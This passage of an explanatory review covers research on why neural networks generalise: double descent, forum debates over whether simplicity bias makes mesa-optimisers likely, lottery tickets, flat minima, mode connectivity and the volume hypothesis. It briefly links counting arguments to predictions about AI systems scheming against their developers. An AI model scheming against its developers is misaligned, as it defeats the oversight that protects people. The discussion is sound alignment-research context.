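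Here the second descent does not get below the first minimum, but in neural networks it often does. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated double descent in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in transformers on translation. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with a training error of at most about 0.1. Test error peaked when this number was close to the size of the training set.

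A network can cross the threshold in three ways. Widening it and training it for longer both raise its effective complexity, so a network can overfit and then recover with more training. Adding data moves the threshold. In one case, four and a half times as much data made the test loss worse, because the network could no longer easily fit all of it. Most of these peaks appeared when the experimenters had randomly mislabelled 10 to 20 per cent of the training examples. Without such noise, the peaks were small or absent.

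### From double descent to mesa-optimisers

Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that networks beyond the threshold all fit the training data, so if a larger one does better on new data, the improvement must come from inductive bias. If SGD is biased roughly towards simplicity, larger networks with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones. Mesa-optimisers are simple, compressed policies, so scale might make them more likely.

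Hubinger suspected that larger networks would be "simpler" if one could count only the essential part of their complexity, but he had no way to measure it. He was not referring to the number of parameters, or to the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the trained weights, which contain a lot of noise. He also wanted to correct a belief that inductive bias stops mattering as datasets and models grow.

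He did not claim to know where the bias comes from, though in a post earlier that month he had mentioned flat minima and lottery tickets as candidates. His guess about lottery tickets was that a network at the threshold needs all its capacity to fit the data, whereas a larger one can fit it using only its winning tickets.

### How general is double descent?

Several commenters doubted the premise. A user called samsamoa pointed out that double descent disappears with early stopping, the common practice of ending training when performance on held-out data stops improving. With early stopping, larger models get steadily better. Hubinger accepted this but replied that larger models could still have better inductive biases. Samsamoa objected to the idea of a sharp change between regimes, since capacity and bias could both improve gradually with size.

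Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought double descent was real in some situations but not clearly in most realistic ones. He therefore took the odd conclusion that larger models are simpler as a reason to doubt the premise. He also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterised, with far more data than they could fit, so behaviour beyond the threshold would hardly matter. But he didn't think the case for mesa-optimisation depended on it. He noted that humans are also underparameterised in this sense and should count as mesa-optimisers.

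Shah had also asked why a bias towards simplicity would help only beyond the threshold, when weight decay, for example, acts throughout training. Hubinger answered that the fewest solutions are available to SGD at the threshold. The linear model supports this, since with two weights only one solution is available. It is harder to see why the same network, trained for longer, would first memorise noise in a harmful way and then in a harmless one.

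Matthew Barnett asked whether a person's concept of a dog was supposed to be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger said no, because the comparison holds only for a fixed set of training data, and a brain has learned from far more data than a classifier. This limits how far the argument applies to scaling, since developers usually enlarge the data along with the network.

One later commenter preferred an explanation based on variance, citing *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, and guessed that Hubinger's arguments would fail if restated in those terms. Variance is the part of the error that comes from the solution's sensitivity to the particular training data. In the linear example, the noise in the two answers moves the two-weight solution by a squared distance of 17, but the three-weight solution by only 4.2. The other 0.8 of the larger model's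 error would remain without any noise. The larger model does better here because noise changes its solution less, and this can happen without the solution having a shorter description.

### Smooth or short

John Maxwell made the most important objection, which was that people in machine learning use "simple" to mean either smoothness (the output changes slowly as the input changes) or short description length. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, while a random walk in small steps is smooth but takes many bits to describe. The argument for mesa-optimisers depends on description length. If SGD is biased towards smooth functions instead, there is no obvious reason for it to find mesa-optimisers.

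The three-weight model illustrates his point. The weights (−3, 0, 0) also fit both examples, and most people would say they have the shorter description because only one weight is non-zero. Gradient descent arrives at (−0.6, 0, 1.2) instead because its norm is smaller, and this lowers the test error. An improvement beyond the threshold is therefore not enough to show a preference for short descriptions.

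But Maxwell went too far in saying he knew of no argument that connects the two properties, because Hinton and van Camp had supplied one in 1993. Under their Gaussian code, the number of bits grows with the square of the weight, so the solution with the smaller norm has the shorter message. However, (−3, 0, 0) is shorter under a code that uses bits mainly for non-zero weights. The claim that SGD prefers short descriptions therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the code.

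Maxwell added that he especially doubted a preference for short descriptions if the flat-minima account was right and the lottery-ticket account wrong. He did not explain why, but presumably he associated flatness with smoothness, since the loss at a flat minimum changes little when the weights change. A winning ticket is a smaller network, which suggests a shorter description. The two accounts differ less on this point than they seem to, because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber valued flat minima for their short descriptions, and a sparse network can still have enough bits to memorise its training set.

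Even if SGD finds compressible solutions, these might not be mesa-optimisers. Compressible functions are a large class, and the ones SGD finds might not include those that run a search. Maxwell suspected that agents come from the act of compression, in which one general method replaces many redundant special cases. A smooth function that can in principle be rewritten as a general method won't necessarily apply that method in a new situation. Maxwell did expect advanced AI systems to eventually need some preference for short descriptions, because removing redundancy is so useful.

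### Loops inside a network

A later commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* raised another objection, to the claim that search is simple. Search algorithms have short programs because they repeat the same few instructions. In a plain feedforward network, each weight acts only once per input, so every repetition needs its own weights. If one step of a search takes 1,000 weights, a program can store the step once and run it ten times, but the network needs ten copies of the step, or 10,000 weights.

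Training also has to find each copy separately. Backpropagation, the method that computes the gradient, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and nothing forces the ten copies to match. If they did come out identical, a compression program could store them once, so the commenter went too far in concluding that loops in such a network are not compressible at all. But gradient descent would not favour identical copies just because they compress better.

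Recurrent networks, which repeatedly apply the same weights to their own output, are the clearest exception, and Maxwell was also less confident of his objections in their case. Transformers apply the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word), but in parallel, so one application cannot build on another within the same layer. The commenter did not consider that a language model writing a long answer takes its own earlier tokens as input, which creates a loop outside the network.

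In another forum discussion, a participant gave a reason to expect some search even without loops: if a single step of optimisation lowers the loss, training will reinforce it, whether or not other layers do anything similar. One attention layer, which combines information across tokens in a transformer, can carry out a step of gradient descent with quite simple weights. The objection about loops therefore applies more to long searches than to short ones. Neither side yet had evidence about whether trained networks plan.

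### Wentworth's tangent space

The lottery-ticket account then drew criticism from within the same community. Many people on the forum took it to mean that a random network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and that training strengthens this subnetwork and weakens the others. Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, thought this implausible for anything complicated. A random network might contain an edge detector, but it is unlikely to contain a unit that responds reliably to dogs, because there are far too many possible functions. Even for ten yes-or-no inputs, there are $2^{1024}$ ways to assign a yes-or-no answer to every combination.

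Commenters objected that researchers had found accurate subnetworks in random networks by deleting weights, in one case reaching 65 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wentworth answered that the units in such a subnetwork do not detect anything, such as dogs, until the deletions disconnect them from the rest of the network. Before that, he argued, their outputs are barely correlated with the presence of a dog, so SGD would not strengthen them.

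His replacement for the subnetworks was what he called the parameter tangent space. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the network's output for input $x$ at weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights. If training changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the output is approximately

$$f(x,\theta_0) + \Delta\theta \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}(x,\theta_0)$$

The tangent space is the set of all functions of this form. Setting the expression equal to the correct answer for each training example gives one linear equation per example, with one unknown per weight. An overparameterised network has more unknowns than equations, so many choices of $\Delta\theta$ fit the data. In Wentworth's account, the functions in the tangent space are the tickets. Training discards those that do not match the data and, in effect, picks one of the rest at random.

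Take a network that computes $abx$, with starting weights $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and one example with input 1 and answer 1. The linear equation is

$$0.5 + 0.5\,\Delta a + \Delta b = 1$$

and its smallest solution is $\Delta a = 0.2$, $\Delta b = 0.4$. The real network then outputs $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$, so the approximation is off by 0.08. In a wide network, many units share the correction, each weight moves much less, and the error shrinks. One commenter protested that the initial gradient would favour common examples over rare ones. Wentworth replied that the claim concerns where training ends, and that gradient descent needs many steps to solve even linear equations.

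According to another reply in the thread, models built on the approximation usually do somewhat worse than the original networks, even on fairly easy problems. They also cannot explain how a network learns new features, because in the limit of infinite width the function each unit computes does not change during training. If the approximation were exact, training could only recombine responses present at the start, so it could not produce a mesa-optimiser whose search procedure required parts that did not yet exist.

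Another commenter objected that Wentworth had started from something closer to the lottery ticket conjecture than to the hypothesis Frankle and Carbin tested. The commenter cited *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* as evidence that even the original hypothesis fails for large networks such as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, whose subnetworks reach full accuracy only when they start from weights taken early in training rather than from the initial weights.

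### Is flatness the same as compression?

Maxwell had treated flatness and short descriptions as rivals. In a separate forum discussion, someone worried that a highly compressed solution would be very sensitive to changes in the weights, so SGD would rarely find it and would end up at a flatter, less compressed one. The reply was that flatness and compression are the same thing. If most weights can vary without harming performance, they store nothing the task needs, so the necessary information must be in the few directions that cannot vary. These directions may be combinations of weights, such as Hessian eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

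This is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument in informal terms, and it is right if flatness means the total number of bits that the weights require. It can fail for other measures of flatness. Using the earlier tolerance of 0.01 and a range from −1 to 1, compare two solutions:

| | Steep directions | Curvature of each | Bits needed | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ravine | 10 | 2,000,000 | 133 | 2,000,000 |
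| Wide bowl | 1,000 | 0.32 | 2,000 | 0.32 |

All other directions are perfectly flat. The ravine has by far the shorter description, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is unstable wherever the curvature exceeds 20, so it could not settle there. The solutions SGD can reach are therefore not always the most compressible ones. The person who raised the worry made much the same point in response, noting that a solution can be flat in most directions and extremely steep in the others.

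### Counting flat directions

In 2022, participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, tried to make these arguments precise. In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar (2022), supervised by Hubinger, considered a network with $N$ weights and $k$ training examples, where $N$ is larger than $k$ and each output is a single number. Each example fixes one output and so removes at most one dimension from the set of solutions. The solutions that fit all the examples therefore typically form a surface of at least $N-k$ dimensions. For a network with 20 weights and four examples, there are at least 16 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing any of the four outputs, to a first approximation.

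There are more such directions if the examples impose overlapping constraints. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output on example $i$ with respect to the weights. At a perfect fit under squared error, the Hessian is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

so its rank, the number of directions with non-zero curvature, equals the number of linearly independent gradients. If two of the four gradients point the same way, the rank is at most 3 and at least 17 directions are flat.

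Hebbar traced this overlap to networks that discard information. Suppose 100 examples produce identical activations at some layer. Their gradients are then the same for every later weight and can differ only for the earlier ones. If only 30 weights come before that layer, the 100 gradients span at most 31 directions. A network that discards irrelevant differences between inputs in its early layers should therefore sit in a flatter region. Training should also reach such a region from more starting points, making it more likely to end there.

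The experiments did not support this. In networks with about 20 weights, trained on four examples, neither the dimension of the solution set nor the complexity of the circuit was a good predictor of which solution training would find. As Hebbar increased the number of weights, training became less likely to find solutions with extra flat directions. Yet the networks' behaviour on new inputs became more consistent between runs, and looked natural without matching any simple circuit. Hebbar had first believed that simple circuits directly caused flatness, but now said he was confused.

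Commenters also found gaps in the theory. One noted that the result about dimensions is a standard theorem of differential geometry, and that the formula for the Hessian does not hold for every loss function or at every minimum. The same commenter warned that "information loss" might only be another name for low rank, since a function that gives the same output for certain inputs is already constant in some sense. Hebbar replied that he had assumed squared error, and that the equality of ranks holds at a perfect fit. Another commenter argued that counting flat directions ignores how steep the others are. Doubling the width of a region in 20 directions multiplies its volume by about a million without changing the number of flat directions.

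A second group in the programme spent eight days on the argument under Wentworth's supervision. They measured compression as the number of weights minus the dimension of the zero-loss set, and trained tiny networks on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For each width, they trained 150 times from different starting weights and counted the Hessian eigenvalues near zero, which correspond to flat directions. They expected most runs to end with the maximum number of flat directions, but the counts spread fairly symmetrically around a slightly lower number. Wider networks reached the maximum less often, in line with Hebbar's result.

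One reason may be that the dimension of a solution set is a poor guide to how many starting points lead to it. The loss $x^2$ on a plane has a line of minima, and gradient descent reaches that line from every starting point. The same is true if the minima form a flat strip, which has one more dimension than a line. Training may also stop as soon as it reaches the edge of a solution set, where there can be fewer flat directions than in the interior.

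The group then used the divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound, taking the prior $P$ to be the distribution over networks before training and $Q$ to be the distribution after it. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ then counts how many bits the data have fixed. Unlike a count of dimensions, it handles partly flat directions and separate solution sets. But a broad region then has a short description only relative to $P$, and the group conceded that this made the argument somewhat vacuous. To show that broad regions contain simple functions in any other sense, they would have needed to know which functions the architecture favours before training.

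## 2020 to 2026: Where winning tickets lie in the loss landscape

A winning ticket is a point in weight space with its deleted weights at zero, so researchers can ask where it lies in the loss landscape and how curved the landscape is there. The forum debates had mostly treated flat minima and lottery tickets as alternatives, but from 2020 several teams studied these questions, mainly with image classifiers.

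### Linear mode connectivity

Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. To test this, researchers mix the two sets of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions and measure the error $E$ of each mixture. The error barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big)$$

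Two networks can fail this test even when they compute the same function. In the two-weight network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$, the weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give the same function, and a curve of perfect solutions joins them. But halfway along the straight line between them, the weights are (0.55, 5.5), the output at $x = 1$ is about 3 instead of 1, and the loss is 2.05. A barrier therefore doesn't prove that two networks have learned different things. The absence of a barrier is more informative, because it shows that both networks lie in one low-error region.

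The term comes from Frankle and colleagues, according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023). In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, they used the barrier to find when the outcome of training is settled. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random data order and different random image alterations. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. They called the network stable at step $k$ if the barrier, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data order, was below 2 percentage points.

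Only LeNet, the small MNIST network, was stable from the start. In the larger networks, two copies with identical starting weights diverged during training, and error along the straight line between them rose to the level of random guessing. These networks became stable only after some training. The results were the same when Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run from step $k$, so the stability was not due to later copies having fewer steps left in which to drift apart.

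### Stability and accuracy after pruning

They then repeated the test on subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning, at the most extreme sparsity for which the method worked at all:

| Network | Full network becomes stable | Pruned subnetwork becomes stable | Accuracy lost when the subnetwork starts from step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | At the start | At the start | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (3%) | Step 500 (0.8%) | 3.2 points |
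| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | Step 1,000 (1.6%) | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 (20%) | Epoch 5 (5.5%) | 2.4 points |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 (16%) | Epoch 6 (3.5%) | 2.4 points |

The subnetworks that were unstable at the start were the ones that were less accurate than the full network after training. Rewinding their weights to a later step made them stable, and they matched the full network's accuracy from about the same step. The small or gradually increased learning rates that Frankle and Carbin needed to find winning tickets also made the subnetworks stable from step 0. This is useful evidence because Frankle and Carbin chose those settings for accuracy, before anyone had measured stability.

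*The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) reports a similar pattern for tickets transferred to a ResNet-32 from shallower networks. Accuracy fell by at most 8.72 points between two trained copies of a ticket from ResNet-20. The drop was 69.72 points for a ticket from ResNet-14, and that ticket was also less accurate.

Networks do not always need to be stable to train well, since the full ResNets reach full accuracy from step 0, when they are still unstable. The step at which a network became stable matched the step from which it could reach full accuracy only when 13 to 51 per cent of ResNet-20's weights remained, or 1.5 to 6.9 per cent of VGG-16's. A lightly pruned network probably has many good solutions within reach, more than a very sparse one does, so it matters little which solution it finds.

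### How many dimensions training needs

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, approached sparsity from the geometry of the landscape. They restricted training to a random flat slice of weight space through the starting point $w_0$:

$$w = w_0 + A\theta$$

$A$ is a fixed random matrix with $d$ columns, and training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $\theta$. Every weight can still change, but as a group they can move in only $d$ independent directions.

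When training was restricted to a few dimensions, no run reached the target loss. Above a certain number of dimensions, nearly every run did, and the change was abrupt. Larsen and colleagues called this number the threshold training dimension. In their small convolutional networks and ResNet-20, it was a small fraction of the number of weights. Reaching a lower loss required more dimensions, while a few steps of ordinary training before the restriction reduced the number required.

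Two random lines in a room almost never meet, but a random plane will almost always cross a line. In the same way, a slice is more likely to hit the set of good solutions if either has more dimensions. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvatures $\lambda_i$, whose lowest point is a distance $R$ from the start, Larsen and colleagues derived an approximate upper bound on the threshold:

$$d^* = \sum_i \frac{R^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}, \qquad r_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_i}}$$

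Here $\varepsilon$ is the target loss, and $r_i$ is how far the weights can move from the bottom in direction $i$ before the loss exceeds it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, a direction of curvature 200 adds almost 1 to the sum, one of curvature 0.02 adds 0.5, and one of curvature 0.0002 adds 0.01. The sum is a soft count of the steep directions. Starting closer to the bottom makes every term smaller, which explains why a little ordinary training helps.

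Like description length, this count depends on all the eigenvalues and not just the largest.

A winning ticket is also trained within a slice, but the slice is aligned with the weight axes and chosen using an earlier training run. Where Larsen and colleagues could compare the two, tickets did no better than random slices, except in one small network on CIFAR-10. However, the comparison put tickets at a disadvantage, because the team pruned after only two epochs, rewound to the initial weights, and at high sparsity sometimes removed a whole layer.

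Slices along the main directions of a full training run did far better, reaching full accuracy with only 20 to 60 dimensions. But this small number doesn't show that the solution is simple, because even the single line from the starting weights to the trained ones contains the trained network.

### What a pruning mask records

In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) used this geometry to explain how pruning finds tickets. In the valley with floor $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$, deleting the smaller weight of the solution (2, 1) takes the network off the floor. Resetting $w_1$ to zero and retraining it then brings the network back to the floor at (2.5, 0). The straight line between the two solutions runs along the floor, so no loss barrier separates them.

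The same pattern appeared in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At higher sparsities, the solutions from successive rounds were linearly connected as long as the subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy. They stopped being connected at the sparsity where accuracy fell. In the early rounds, the network remained in the low-error region after the deletions. In later rounds, the deletions moved it out of that region and retraining brought it back.

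The mask therefore identifies a slice that crosses the low-error region of the previous round's solution, which isn't always the region the full network reached. In the ImageNet experiment, each matching solution was connected to the next, but a barrier separated the earliest from the last. The full network and the first pruned one may also be unconnected, because the full network is often still unstable at the step to which the weights return.

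Even if the slice of weight space left by pruning contains a good solution, SGD still has to reach it. To test this, Paul and colleagues moved the rewound weights in a random direction, by the same distance that the next round of pruning would move them, and resumed training. Whenever pruning gave a matching subnetwork, the displaced network also ended up linearly connected to the undisturbed one. SGD can evidently return to the same region after a disturbance as large as a round of pruning, which helps to explain why sparse networks need to be stable.

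Paul and colleagues defined these regions by test error, so a matching ticket generalises well because it ends in a region that already had low test error. Their results don't explain why the earlier solution generalised.

### Curvature limits the pruning rate

The formula for slices also predicts how much one round can prune. If the deletions move the weights a distance $R$, the largest fraction that can go is about the average, over all directions, of

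$$\frac{r_i^2}{R^2+r_i^2}$$

Suppose that 90 per cent of directions have a curvature of 0.02 and the rest have a curvature of 200, that the tolerated error is 0.01, and that pruning moves the weights by 0.5. The limit on pruning is then 72 per cent of the weights. If the curvature of the flatter directions rises to 0.08, the limit drops to 45 per cent.

Paul and colleagues estimated all the Hessian eigenvalues and found that the formula predicted fairly well when random pruning would fail. Deleting the smallest weights worked slightly beyond the limit, because small weights tended to lie along flatter directions. Curvature rose with each round, so the limit fell, which is why deleting most of the weights at once does worse than pruning in stages. By adjusting the fraction of weights pruned at each round, they reached in seven rounds a sparsity on CIFAR-100 that had taken eleven rounds at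 a constant 20 per cent.

Retraining matters because it produces more small weights to delete. Continued training at a low step size does not produce them, so the next deletions move the network further and it loses accuracy sooner.

The flatter the loss landscape around a solution, the more weights pruning can remove before SGD has to move to a new region. This is the closest quantitative link between the flat-minima and lottery-ticket accounts.

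### Relearning the pruned solution

A ticket might still take its own path to its region. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) compared tickets with the trained, pruned networks that supplied their masks. The comparison used LeNet-5 on MNIST with 95 per cent of its weights removed, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80 per cent removed and the remaining weights rewound to their values at about epoch 6.

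Winning tickets started closer to the pruned network than new random weights did, and were much closer after training. In ResNet-50, the final distance averaged 39 for tickets and 216 for networks with the same mask but new starting weights. The tickets were also linearly connected to the pruned network, while a loss barrier separated the other networks from it.

Their predictions were similar too. These are the results for ResNet-50, with five networks of each kind:

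| Networks | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the five combined | Predictions that differ from the pruned network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.73% | 76.27% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.16% | 74.05% | 20.3% |
| Separately trained and pruned | 75.65% | 77.80% | 16.2% |

Combining networks improves accuracy when they make different mistakes. Combining tickets raised accuracy by only about half a point, compared with more than two points for separately pruned networks. Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the solution from which the mask came. LeNet-5 tickets relearned nearly the same solution, disagreeing with the pruned network on only 0.9 per cent of test images. For ResNet-50, the solutions were similar but clearly not identical.

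They also measured the squared length of the gradient, which predicts how much the next step will lower the loss. At the start of training, it was small for tickets, as it was for other sparse networks. Tickets seem to benefit from where they start in the loss landscape rather than from an unusually steep path to a solution.

These results weaken the idea that a winning ticket is a lucky draw of starting weights. A mask comes from a trained network, so it carries information about where training ended, and a ticket's success is weak evidence of what the starting weights could have done without the mask. The starting weights still matter, because SGD misses the region when the same mask is used with new weights. Bebchuk and Shavit likewise describe a ticket as a mask together with its initial values.

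### Tickets in sharp minima

In *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective*, Sakamoto and Sato (2022) noticed an apparent conflict between the two accounts. Without rewinding, pruning finds tickets in deep networks only at small step sizes, and training with small steps tends to end in sharp minima. Their measurements on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 confirmed that tickets ended in sharper minima than subnetworks of the same sparsity trained with large steps.

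The flatter subnetworks had worse test accuracy, but they also had higher training loss. This makes them weak evidence against the flat-minima account, which concerns solutions that fit the training data about equally well.

Sakamoto and Sato then tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) at the small step size:

| Network and data | Weights removed | Hessian trace, SGD | Hessian trace, SAM | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM |
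|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1,556 | 365 | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 95% | 6,340 | 758 | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 107 | 67 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 95% | 411 | 226 | 66.4% | 70.5% |

Tickets therefore don't have to be sharp, and the flatter ones were at least as accurate. But the largest drop in sharpness did not improve accuracy. Sakamoto and Sato also chose SAM's radius by test accuracy, which slightly favours SAM.

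At the large step size, SAM did not help ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy still fell as pruning continued. A suitable penalty on the distance between the weights and their starting values let pruning find tickets even with large steps, whereas ordinary weight decay did not. Distance from the start thus seems to matter more than sharpness. This agrees with the work on connectivity, since large steps could easily carry a sparse network out of the region that its mask was made for.

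The small step size has a drawback. When Sakamoto and Sato trained with many randomly changed labels, test accuracy generally kept improving as they increased the step size, even beyond the sizes at which pruning could find tickets on clean data.

They also adapted the PAC-Bayes bound to pruned networks, with one term for the mask and another for the surviving weights' distance from their starting values. Across ResNet-20 subnetworks trained with different step sizes, this version tracked test accuracy better than one that measured distance from zero. But the bound guarantees almost nothing about the error itself. Under their formula, a mask that keeps 10 per cent of the weights adds about 0.33 nats for each weight in the full network. With about 270,000 weights and 50,000 images, the mask term alone raises the upper bound on error to about 94 per cent, which is worse than guessing among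 ten classes.

Tartaglione, Bragagnolo and Grangetto (2020), in *Pruning artificial neural networks*, report a pruned network that generalises even though it lies in a sharp minimum. They gradually removed 99.57 per cent of the weights of LeNet-5 during training on MNIST, and compared the result with what they called a one-shot solution. The gradually pruned network had larger leading Hessian eigenvalues but slightly better test accuracy.

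This counts against the idea that sharp minima always generalise worse, but it is not evidence that tickets are sharp. The one-shot solution appears to be the same sparse network with its surviving weights reset to their starting values and retrained, which would make it the ticket, and it was the flatter of the two. Tartaglione and colleagues showed the curvature for only one architecture and data set.

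### Sharpness in networks of different sizes

These experiments compare sparse networks with one another. Comparing a ticket with the full network is harder, because pruning can lower one common measure of curvature while raising another. In the two-weight valley, the full network's eigenvalues are 10 and 0. Deleting the second weight leaves a single curvature of 8. The trace falls from 10 to 8, so the pruned network looks flatter by that measure, but the average curvature per weight rises from 5 to 8 and the flat direction is gone.

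Sakamoto and Sato discuss three ways to define the sharpness of a pruned network:

- Disturb only the surviving weights. This is the definition they use, and it is reasonable for networks of equal sparsity.
- Disturb the deleted weights as well. The pruned network may then no longer be at a minimum, since restoring some of those weights could lower the loss.
- Restore the deleted weights, retrain the whole network and measure that. He and colleagues did this and found tickets sharper than the original network, but the measurement is of a different network from the ticket.

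None of these measures compares a ticket fairly with the full network. Paul and colleagues saw curvature rise from round to round, probably also in part because pruning removes flatter directions first, which raises the average curvature of those that remain. Their prediction uses only the directions available in each round, so it does not depend on comparing sizes. Description length would be a better common measure if it included the bits needed to record which weights survive.

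### Whether the accounts conflict

The winning tickets that Sakamoto and Sato found in sharp minima conflict with the flat-minima account only if lower curvature reliably means better generalisation, which studies of unpruned networks had already made doubtful. The work on slices and masks instead treats flatness as the number of directions in which a solution can move without raising the loss much. Flatness in this sense explains why winning tickets exist, because with enough such directions, a low-error region extends far enough to contain sparse networks that pruning can find.

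This explanation does not need the lottery ticket conjecture, because a wide region would contain sparse solutions whether or not any one subnetwork was responsible for the full network's success. The evidence comes from image classifiers and does not rule out a looser kind of selection among features. Why SGD reaches regions with low test error remains unexplained.

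## 2020 to 2026: Whether the volume of good solutions is enough

SGD may reach regions with low test error simply because those regions are large. If one region is twice as wide as another in each of $N$ directions, it has $2^N$ times the volume. Even a region only 1 per cent wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume. A search that is not biased towards either region would therefore be far more likely to land in the wider one.

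The volume hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise occupy far more of weight space than those that don't. If this is true, almost any method that fits the data would find a setting that generalises, so gradient descent doesn't need a bias towards such settings.

The hypothesis is about total volume, which can differ greatly from the volume of a single region. Suppose networks generalise well in one wide region of volume 1,000 and badly in a million narrow regions of volume 1 each. A random solution will come from a narrow region about 999 times in 1,000, even though the wide region is by far the largest. Measuring the region around one trained network therefore cannot confirm the hypothesis, and neither can counting solutions without regard to their volume. The limits of counting matter for later arguments that use counts to predict whether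 AI systems would scheme against their developers.

### Deliberately bad solutions

Huang, Emam and colleagues reported an early test in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020). They trained an image classifier with 11 gradient-based methods and two that do not use gradients. Every method generalised far better than a linear model, which they took as a sign that the shape of the loss landscape matters more than the choice of optimiser.

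They also produced bad solutions on purpose by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. A network poisoned this way still fits the correct examples but does badly on new data. The low-loss regions around poisoned networks were much smaller than those around normal ones.

This suggests that very bad solutions are rare, but it doesn't show how good a typical solution is. A random solution could be much better than a poisoned network and still be much worse than the solutions SGD finds.

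### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD behaves roughly as if it drew a solution at random. Bayesian inference gives each hypothesis a starting probability, rules out hypotheses that contradict the data, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Here the hypotheses are the functions a network can compute, and each function's starting probability is the chance that random initial weights compute it.

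Suppose three functions fit the training data, and random weights compute them with probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. Rescaled to sum to 100 per cent, these become 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If SGD were an exact Bayesian sampler, it would find the first function in 60 per cent of training runs, and its only contribution would be to fit the data. But *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) states that the approximation behind this argument requires infinitely wide networks.

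The argument also needs a reason why random weights should favour functions that generalise. One reason is that many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings. For example, if an input must pass through three switches in a row, each on or off at random, it gets through in only one of the eight possible settings. In the other seven, the input has no effect on the network's output. With ten switches, it has no effect in 1,023 of 1,024 settings.

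Pakman and colleagues cite Pérez and colleagues (2019), who found evidence that the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function falls roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a bias towards simplicity, not as a separate explanation.

This connects volume to description length. Suppose random weights compute the correct function with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A code based on random draws then needs 20 bits to specify the function. Drawing networks at random will find it after about a million attempts, so there are only about a million candidates to choose from. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs fits 176 random examples with probability $0.9^{176}$, about nine in a billion. The chance that any of a million such functions fits them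 all is less than 1 per cent. This calculation does not depend on the number of weights. Pakman and colleagues attribute the argument to two papers from 2024, which prove versions of it.

### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis by removing gradient descent. Their guess-and-check method redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. Any success on new data must then come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. They found that, with few training examples, guess and check was about as accurate on new data as SGD.

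The method is practical only for tiny data sets. A function that assigns labels at random has a one in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 images in two classes, and a one in $10^{30}$ chance of fitting 30 images in ten classes. Random networks can have better odds than random labelling, but the computation needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Peleg and Hein found that Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unsuitable weights. In one test, they generated 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD scored 83.6 per cent on new images and guess and check scored 82.8 per cent. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent, while guess and check stayed about the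 same. A typical random solution therefore made more than four times as many mistakes as a network trained with SGD from standard starting weights.

The scale of the weights matters to SGD because of the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

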